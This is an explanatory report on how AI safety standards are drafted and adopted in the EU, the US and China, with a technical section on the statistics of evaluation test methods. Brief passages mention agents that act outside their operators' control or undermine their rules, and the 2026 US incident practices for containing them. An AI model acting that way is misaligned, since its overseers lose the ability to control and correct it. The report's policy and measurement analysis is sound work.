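# National safety standards for advanced AI: how they are made and adopted, and what national capability adds

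## What a safety standard for advanced AI is, and who makes one

A safety standard for advanced AI is an agreed document that sets out what a developer must do, or how a tester must examine a model, for the model's risks to count as managed. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, and the agents that companies build on them, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Government evaluators concentrate on the danger that models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. Agents that act outside their operators' control have also become a concern.

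Engineers have used standards for boilers, electrical plugs and aircraft parts for more than a century, and safety laws in many countries rely on them. The first international standard for managing AI within an organisation appeared only in December 2023. It applies both to firms that use AI to sort job applications and to those that train the largest models. Such standards often use the word "shall", but their requirements bind only those who choose to follow them or must do so under a law or contract.

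### Standards, regulations and neighbouring documents

The most widely shared definitions come from trade law. Annex 1 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, defines a **technical regulation** as a document that sets out product characteristics or their related processes and production methods, and with which compliance is mandatory. It defines a **standard** as a document "approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and with which compliance is voluntary. Either may deal only with terminology or labelling. When a legislature copies a standard into law, the standard can become a technical regulation without any change to its text.

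Annex 1 also defines **conformity assessment** as any procedure used, directly or indirectly, to determine whether a product meets the relevant requirements. These procedures include sampling, testing, inspection, verification, accreditation and approval. A safety evaluation, such as a test of how well a model can break into a computer network, therefore counts as conformity assessment only when a standard or regulation contains a requirement that the result can be checked against.

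The treaty fits AI imperfectly because it covers products but not services, and developers sell access to many frontier models as an online service. It also defines "standard" narrowly, as a voluntary document. According to an explanatory note in Annex 1, the international guide from which the WTO took its terms allows a standard to be mandatory or voluntary. China uses the word in this wider sense. *What's in China's New National Standard*, from the policy site Geopolitechs, describes two kinds of standard issued by the Standardization Administration of China: mandatory ones, whose numbers usually start with "GB", and recommended ones, marked "GB/T". In WTO terms, the mandatory ones are technical regulations and only the GB/T documents are standards.

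Guidance is harder to distinguish from a standard. It recommends steps, usually without requirements that an auditor could find met or unmet. In autumn 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. ExecutiveGov reported that the practices deal with agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules. For example, a developer should confirm that it has contained the agents before letting them resume work. The WTO definition of a standard includes "guidelines" and does not require consensus, so a trade lawyer could call this document a standard. This report uses the word only for documents that set requirements or methods.

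China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes texts of the same intermediate sort. Geopolitechs describes its technical documents as preparation for national standards, or as "quasi-standards" while no national standard exists. Some have less weight than that. In May 2026 the committee issued an ethics and safety guideline for AI applications which, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), creates no new rules and gathers existing law and common industry practice into one reference, mainly with smaller companies in mind. (SESEC is the office of a European standards expert posted to China.)

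A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies sign. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with input from developers, academics and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and a regulator can check whether they keep their commitments.

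Developers also write their own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2024, names levels of capability at which the company intends to strengthen its safeguards. Its content is closer to a safety standard for frontier models than much of what standards bodies have published, but it does not come from a recognised body. The company writes and interprets the framework itself, and can amend it.

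### Four kinds of standard

A vocabulary standard sets out what terms mean. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines basic AI terms, including "AI system", so that an auditor in Seoul and a developer in Paris use them with the same meaning.

Test-method standards specify how to measure a system, so that two laboratories examining the same one get comparable results. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, describes how to assess classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam.

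A management-process standard sets requirements mainly for the organisation rather than the model. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It sets no limit on how capable of harm a model may be.

A performance threshold sets how good a result must be. The nearest example for generative AI comes from China. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended national standard with basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. A TC260 technical document on the same subject had already set numerical thresholds in February 2024. Testers were to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to pass. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample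 of questions that it ought not to answer. These thresholds cover what a chatbot tells the public, including political content, but not whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

The four kinds of standard are at very different stages for frontier models. Vocabulary and management-process standards exist and apply to a frontier developer as they do to any other firm. Agreed test methods for dangerous capabilities barely exist. Agreed thresholds are even rarer, because a threshold is of little use until laboratories can measure the quantity it limits. That quantity is often uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

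NIST is still working on the groundwork. According to a NIST announcement, its report AI 800-3 argues that evaluations of language models are more statistically valid when evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyse the results. The need for such basic advice suggests that the field is far from a settled method. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency also launched a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, meaning test material held back from general circulation.

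Under the WTO treaty's code for standards bodies, these bodies should, wherever appropriate, base requirements on a product's performance rather than its design. AI safety standards, however, have so far dealt mostly with developers' procedures. Thresholds for dangerous model capabilities come mainly from company frameworks, so each developer sets its own.

### Who writes them

The international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the two worldwide standards organisations, ISO and IEC, set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, and it produced the three ISO/IEC documents above. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, drafts harmonised standards for the AI Act. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission's request for the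 AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not frontier models as such, which is one reason the EU has a code of practice for them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It publishes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, but it does not regulate anyone. Its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has had two earlier names, evaluates advanced models.

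TC260 is a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, and its interest in AI safety has grown quickly. On 20 March 2026 it announced WG9, a working group for AI safety standards (Trivium China, *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards*, 2026). AI safety was also the main theme when the committee met in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April (SESEC, *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026). By mid-May WG9 had 16 proposed national standards to consider at a plenary attended by over 350 people from more than 200 organisations (Trivium China, *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026). Attendance on that scale shows that Chinese firms want to take part in the process, but it is little indication of how strict the standards will be.

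The committee's subject matter has also widened. In September 2025, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 added loss of control over AI to the risks the committee tracks. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes a later draft that sorts AI applications into five security levels. The strictest applicable criterion decides an application's overall level. The risks listed in the draft include those to computer systems, the physical world and human cognition.

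AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI. They do not approve standards, but the methods they develop are a natural basis for test-method standards. The United Kingdom opened the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and it has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement.

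### One US body, three names

The American institute has moved furthest from its original name. The Biden administration established it within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, following its 2023 executive order on AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems. The agreements were memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024, that gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. That November the institute set up a taskforce on national security testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed, and a note later added to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* puts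 its membership at more than ten agencies as of May 2026.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, but its purpose changed. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and for research on commercial AI systems.

The centre's third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies need not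 change earlier regulations or contracts. By the next day NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. The centre's new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA carried a wire report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In the new acronym, CAISSI, "AI" stands for "Advancing Innovation".

The order defines SI as the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, although in philosophy and computer science "superintelligence" usually means a machine far beyond human ability. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq, summarises the legal definition as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 is very similar. The two could diverge, however, because the order gave the president's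 science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition that reflects the abilities of today's frontier systems. The Mondaq analysis warns of a widening gap between federal terms and those used in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. Such a gap is a practical nuisance for a standards committee, because a test result or certificate from one country is accepted in another only if both agree on what it covers.

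The centre's work seems to have changed less than its name. NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 "point of contact" sentence almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is to help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks". It is also to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensure US "dominance" of international SI standards. The same office therefore tests American models and promotes American interests in the committees where countries agree on how to test them.

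### National capability and legal authority

A country can be strong in AI in several largely unrelated ways. **Industrial capability** means having its own leading developers, computing power and market share. **Evaluation capability** means having the staff, money, model access and methods to test advanced AI independently of those developers. **Quality infrastructure** is the engineers' term for the standards body, the measurement institute, the accreditation body that vouches for laboratories, and the laboratories themselves.

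The United States has the leading developers and a measurement institute, NIST, that also accredits laboratories, but these strengths have not guaranteed a well-resourced AI safety body. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had about an eighth of the budget of its counterpart in Britain, which has a much smaller frontier industry.

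Legal authority, the power to require a test, a correction or a halt, is a separate matter. American evaluators got early access to models under the 2024 memoranda because two companies agreed to it, and CAISI's agreements remain voluntary. The EU has few leading developers, but its law lets the Commission demand information about general-purpose models and fine the companies that provide them. The authority does not have to belong to a ministry, since the WTO definitions allow for non-governmental bodies with legal power to enforce a technical regulation.

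To change what developers do, a standard may need industrial capability, good evaluators, accredited laboratories or legal authority behind it. A government with the developers on its own soil can summon their executives and buy their products. One with good evaluators can check a company's claims wherever the company is based, provided it gets access to the model. Accredited laboratories let buyers who cannot test anything themselves rely on a certificate, and legal authority lets a government bind developers who would rather not take part. Which of these is necessary matters most to the many countries that have no frontier developer and are unlikely to get one. If industrial capability is indispensable, they can do little more than adopt what others write. If evaluators or legal powers are enough, they can develop those themselves.

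## How a standard is drafted and agreed

The European Union, the United States and China have set procedures for drafting AI standards, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision. In Europe, national standards bodies vote on the text, and the European Commission then decides whether to give it legal effect. The US agency NIST writes its own documents and approves them after taking public comments. In China, a committee of the state standards administration organises the drafting, and the administration issues the standard.

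### Europe: from the Commission's request to the Official Journal

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the European route for the AI Act. It describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run, meaning the company's own rules for designing, testing, documenting and maintaining its products. Like the other standards the Commission requested for the act, it does not deal specifically with frontier models, but its history shows what each step involves and roughly how long a European standard for them might take if the Commission requested one.

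The European Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, as it explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent a request for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025 with an amended version covering high-risk systems. The recipients were CEN and CENELEC, two private-law organisations that had set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. They must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts ten subjects in the programme, among them risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

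Experts appointed by national standards bodies then write the drafts in working groups. Danish Standards runs the committee's secretariat. The convenor of Working Group 2, which was responsible for EN 18286, is from Small Business Standards, an organisation that represents small firms and receives EU funding. Seven Commission officials had observer seats on the committee in February 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but do not write the text and cannot vote. The Commission says it may check whether a standard fits the law but may not otherwise interfere with the technical content.

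JTC 21 might have avoided much of this work by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international management standard. But the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the standard and the act define risk differently and have different objectives. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, while the act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A firm could therefore manage its risks well in ISO's sense and still give too little attention to the job applicants its software rejects.

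In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. Their main concerns were how detailed the technical requirements should be, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. The Commission wanted to find such problems early. When it had relied on outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, it had often learned only at the end that a standard did not meet the conditions for legal recognition.

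When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments from any interested party in their own countries and vote on the draft. The Greek standards body posted CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website for comments ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Longterm Wiki dates the start of the enquiry to 30 October 2025, which agrees with the October date on the draft. Ordinarily the committee then revises the text in light of the comments, and the national bodies vote again on the final version in what is called the formal vote.

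According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, announced the standard's publication on 24 July. A company could then build its quality system around the standard, but doing so did not yet bring any legal benefit.

For that, the Commission has to assess the finished standard and cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. It chose to have its own staff assess the AI standards, using a checklist it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for outside consultants. Under the checklist, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. A standard should not reinterpret the law, and its requirements should deal with the design and properties of the product,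 not the company's competence or resources.

EN 18286 fits that last criterion poorly, because a quality management standard is mostly about the company. The mismatch comes from the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The criterion on reproducible tests would be harder to meet in a standard on dangerous capabilities, because there are hardly any agreed methods for testing them.

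EN 18286 passed, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as applying from 14 October 2026, and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. On these dates, the standard took legal effect just under a year after the enquiry opened and more than three years after the first request.

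Citation brings the presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows EN 18286 counts as meeting the act's requirements for a quality management system. A member state or the European Parliament may object that a cited standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard fails the assessment before citation, the Commission can write its own technical rules, known as common specifications. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so for AI, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

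### The missed deadline and the skipped vote

The AI Act standards were due by August 2025, but Smith reported in spring 2025 that CEN and CENELEC expected to adopt them only in 2026. He attributes the delay partly to the size of the programme, the organisations' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. He adds that JTC 21 had to find agreement among hundreds of experts from 35 countries, an unusually large and varied membership, and that the Commission had asked for standards on parts of the act where no established practice existed.

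The last of these reasons matters most for frontier AI. More staff and better management can speed up a committee that is choosing between known methods. They help less when engineers do not yet know what works, because the committee must then wait for research or invent an answer itself.

Standards are often late in the EU, even for familiar products. Smith cites a cement standard that has been under revision for over a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them planned to pay for an outside assessment instead of declaring compliance themselves. Providers of high-risk AI faced a similar prospect. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, an amending regulation postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly to allow time to finish the standards.

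By then CEN and CENELEC had also shortened their own procedure. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Under the changes described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft was then positive, the organisations could publish it without the formal vote.

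The drawback of skipping the vote is that, under the decision, JTC 21 leaves comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. A national body that supports a draft overall but wants a weak clause fixed must therefore either vote yes in the enquiry and wait for a second edition, or vote against a text that companies badly need. Meanwhile, companies will build their systems around the first edition, and auditors will learn to check against it. Consensus in standards work normally means that a committee has tried to resolve serious objections before publication, and this procedure postpones some of that effort until afterwards.

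The committee's experts were already having heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. He attributes these debates to the difficulty of producing sound standards with broad support in time for the law, which was then due to apply in August 2026.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The drafting group's texts would still go to the working groups for final comments and then to a public enquiry open to everyone. Work on the next version would start immediately after publication. This is a good answer to the charge that the shortcut shuts people out, though a weaker one on consensus, because participants in the enquiry can stop the first edition but have lost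 the usual chance to improve it.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement of the finished standard, does not describe the voting, so it is unclear whether EN 18286 took the shortcut. The draft was close to enquiry when the boards met, and it needed less help than the six drafts that went to the small group.

### The United States: NIST drafts, the public comments, NIST decides

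NIST's procedure has fewer steps and no vote. The agency writes a draft, often after asking the public for information, and posts it online with a deadline for comments. Anyone may comment, including foreign companies and governments. NIST decides which comments to accept, revises the text, and then publishes it, or issues another draft if the changes are large.

A current example is SP 2400-801, a draft on AI evaluation that NIST published on 24 November 2026. The comment period runs for 90 days, until 22 February 2027, so the final version is very unlikely to appear before the spring. The full process took 18 months for NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST asked for information in July 2021, published drafts in March and August 2022, and issued the final text in January 2023.

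Companies can also influence the work before a draft appears. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to support its AI Safety Institute. Members contribute through task groups, where an engineer from an AI developer can explain why a proposed test would not work. NIST gains knowledge it does not have in-house, and members are heard earlier than people who first see the text when it goes online.

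The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's AI centre started in early 2026, starts at an earlier stage of the process because there are few settled practices for agents to put into a standard. It combines research on agent security with support for technical standards that industry writes itself. The plan is for the government to bring companies together to agree on how agents identify themselves and connect to other software.

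NIST can also work much faster, as it did with the voluntary incident practices that it wrote with two security agencies in October 2026.

This process produces guidance or a proposed method, backed by NIST's reputation. To become a consensus standard in the usual sense, a NIST text has to go through a private standards organisation or an international committee such as SC 42, whose members hold their own votes. Many American companies follow NIST documents without waiting for that.

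### China: TC260 and its new working group

In China, the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, develops AI safety standards. Companies, research institutes and universities that belong to the committee propose subjects to one of its working groups. Proposals that win support go to the Standardization Administration of China, which decides whether they become official projects. A team from member organisations then writes a draft, and the committee publishes it for comment and reviews the revised text. The administration approves and issues the final version, usually as a recommended standard.

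The committee often covers a subject in a less formal document before it issues a national standard. Its technical document on generative AI, which contains the pass rates for chatbot answers, came out about 20 months before the national standard on the same subject took effect. In that time, companies could follow the technical document and the committee could see which requirements caused trouble. This method suits a field that changes quickly. European committees have no close equivalent, because a draft harmonised standard has no official use until it is finished.

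TC260 also publishes frameworks, which list risks and ways to reduce them without setting requirements. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, listed the danger that AI could one day become uncontrollable. Version 2.0 expanded on that danger a year later. Committee members can learn from these frameworks which subjects are likely to win official support.

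Events after Framework 2.0, which revised the list of risks, fit that reading. Six months later, in March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, its working group for AI safety standards, and by mid-May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards. Each of the 16 still needs approval as a project, a draft, a round of comments and a review, and some will probably be dropped or merged. The framework also addresses loss of control, but a standard on it may not follow soon, because Chinese drafters, like everyone else, have difficulty saying how a laboratory should measure it.

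### Speed, openness and industry influence

EN 18286 took more than three years from request to legal effect, against 18 months for NIST's framework and 20 for the Chinese standard on generative AI. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the Chinese count starts from a finished technical document. The European standard also gives companies legal protection that the NIST framework does not, so more people have reason to argue over its wording. EN 18286 was still faster than the average European standard, which takes about six years, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026).

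NIST is fast largely because it has to satisfy only itself and the government above it. This also makes its work easier to redirect, as the changes to its AI centre's name and purpose show. A European standard is harder to start or redirect because national bodies from dozens of countries have a say in it. Most of those countries have no frontier developer, but they can vote on a European standard, whereas they can only comment on NIST's work.

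Each procedure has a public stage at which outsiders can read a draft and respond. The procedures differ more in how much the public can learn about what happens before that stage. The European case is the best documented because Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, spent almost two years trying to find out who was writing the AI standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) sent questions to the European Commission in December 2024. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle for standards organisations and points to the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which participants hear at the start of every meeting. The code also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. In May 2025 CEO asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and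 minutes of Working Group 2, which is responsible for EN 18286. The Commission answered in August that it did not hold them. CEN and CENELEC keep such documents on an internal platform, which shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the inquiry opened on 26 September. The complainants wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. They relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an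 overriding public interest in letting people read them.

The Commission accepted both judgments but denied that they covered drafts and minutes. It argued that these documents are not part of EU law, because a standard becomes part of it only when cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to documents from the drafting stage. The Commission's distinction may be legally sound, but it gives the public its strongest right to see a standard only after the chance to change it has passed.

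The complainants also alleged that a few large companies dominate the work. In response, the Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey weakens the claim that industry has a simple majority. It is weaker evidence of who shapes the text, because some experts put in more hours than others and an "independent" may be a consultant with clients. Outsiders cannot test either side's account because there is no public list of affiliations.

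The Commission added that companies should be at the centre of the process because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Other interests also take part in JTC 21. The European Trade Union Confederation leads its Task Group Inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The task group's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help outsiders follow the work and join it. But funding limits what such groups can do. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, which has to cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold these organisations back.

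Companies can also influence standards where no committee votes on them. In the United States they can do so through NIST's consortium and comment periods, and through the AI centre, which is officially industry's main contact in government. In China they sit in the working groups and help write the drafts, as the attendance of more than 200 organisations at WG9's May meeting suggests. However, a state body decides which projects go ahead and which texts it issues. A Chinese developer may therefore have considerable influence over the wording of a requirement but much less over whether the requirement exists.

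On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to make the AI standards work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed a reform on 6 October. Its draft Standardisation Regulation would set clearer deadlines, cut the average time for a European standard from about six years to four, make the process more transparent, and allow more use of alternative technical specifications. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to consider the proposal.

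## How safety evaluations become standard test methods

A standards committee can settle wording by discussion and votes, but different laboratories have to run a test and get much the same answer to show that it works. Most safety evaluations of advanced AI are still research experiments. A developer or a government institute designs one for a particular model, adjusts it along the way and reports what it found. Turning such an experiment into a standard method means specifying in advance most of the choices that the researchers were free to change.

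### What a test needs before a standard can cite it

The test must measure a defined property. "Dangerous at hacking" is too vague for two laboratories to test in the same way. A much more precise property is "takes control of a simulated company network of a given design, without human help and within a given budget." *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* adapts a method from political science in which the evaluator turns a broad concept into an explicit definition, writes a scoring procedure for it, and then applies that procedure to individual cases. The paper argues that evaluators of generative AI must be just as explicit about the context of use and the metric. According to NIST, many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

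A standard test method must also specify the protocol: what the model is told, which tools it gets, how long it may work, how many attempts count, and who or what scores them.

A standard test method must have a known margin of error, because a measured success rate of 60% means little if the true rate could be 35% or 80%. A laboratory should get similar results when it repeats the test on the same model (repeatability), and so should other laboratories (reproducibility). Without reproducibility, a certificate would depend on which laboratory the company hired.

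Finally, evaluators have to tie the pass mark to harm. Nobody can yet calculate the score at which a model becomes dangerous the way an engineer can calculate the load at which a lift cable breaks. Evaluators therefore need a risk model, which is an argument linking the score to harm, for example that a model with a given success rate would let an unskilled criminal break into real companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models.

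Standards bodies have had trouble meeting these conditions even for simpler software. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, told a conference in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate older, predictive systems (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*). Companies still use those systems widely, so the committees cannot drop them to work on agents.

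### What a score refers to

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. An evaluator may want to know only how well the model does on those items, but more often wants to know how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

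Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and an evaluator puts each one to a model ten times. The model gets the same 60 right every time and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with practically no uncertainty. But its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, because a different sample of 100 questions would have contained a different mix of easy and hard ones. Asking the same questions more times would not narrow that range.

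In symbols, with *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

σ²(between)/*n* + σ²(within)/(*nk*)

where σ²(between) is how much the model's success rate varies from one question to another, and σ²(within) is how inconsistent it is on a single question. For benchmark accuracy only the second term counts. More attempts shrink the second term, but only more questions shrink the first.

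As a shortcut, evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but makes those for benchmark accuracy too wide. NIST also found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A standard with a pass mark therefore has to specify which accuracy the mark applies to, or a developer and an auditor could draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

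The report says evaluators should state their statistical model and its assumptions, and it suggests using a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the analyst estimates both from the data. NIST's researchers tried the approach on 22 frontier language models and three common benchmarks. The error bars for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averaging, but the method requires more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check.

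The method also revealed patterns that an average score doesn't show. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels predicted very little about how the models performed. On two groups of tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83%. On the tasks about simple tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the tasks about logical fallacies, performance varied less between questions, but the models were less consistent when given the same question again.

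That difference would matter a great deal in a safety test, because two models with the same average success rate could pose different problems for a defender. If a model always succeeds at some kinds of attack and always fails at others, the defender can list the weaknesses to fix. But if it succeeds occasionally at every kind, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed with any of them.

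NIST demonstrated all this on question-and-answer benchmarks, where it is easy to imagine a large population of similar questions. Tests of dangerous capabilities often consist of a few long tasks that experts built by hand. It is much harder to say what population of real attacks those tasks represent, and no statistical model can determine this.

### How many runs are enough

AISI has tested models on a simulated network task in which a model must complete a long series of steps without help. In one set of results the model completed 3 runs out of 10, and in a later set 6 out of 10. Suppose a standard required stronger safeguards for any model whose true success rate on the task exceeds 50%. The first result would suggest a success rate below that threshold, and the second a rate above it.

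The data do not support either conclusion. A common way to calculate the uncertainty in a small sample is the Wilson interval. With an observed success rate *p* over *n* runs, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table applies the formula to AISI's two results and to two invented ones.

| Completed runs | Observed rate | 95% interval | Relation to a 50% threshold |
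|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (AISI) | 30% | 11–60% | Unsettled |
| 6 of 10 (AISI) | 60% | 31–83% | Unsettled |
| 9 of 10 (invented) | 90% | 60–98% | Above |
| 60 of 100 (invented) | 60% | 50.2–69% | Just above |

With ten runs, the whole interval falls on one side of 50% only if there are nine or ten successes, or one or none. The two AISI results also do not show on their own that performance improved. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the difference between them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

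To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 5 points either way with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 385, independent runs. If a fault in the test environment spoils every run in the same way, the result will be precise but wrong. Runs on one simulated network measure only how well the model attacks that network, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Evaluators who want to generalise to other networks have to build more of them, which costs far more than running an existing one again.

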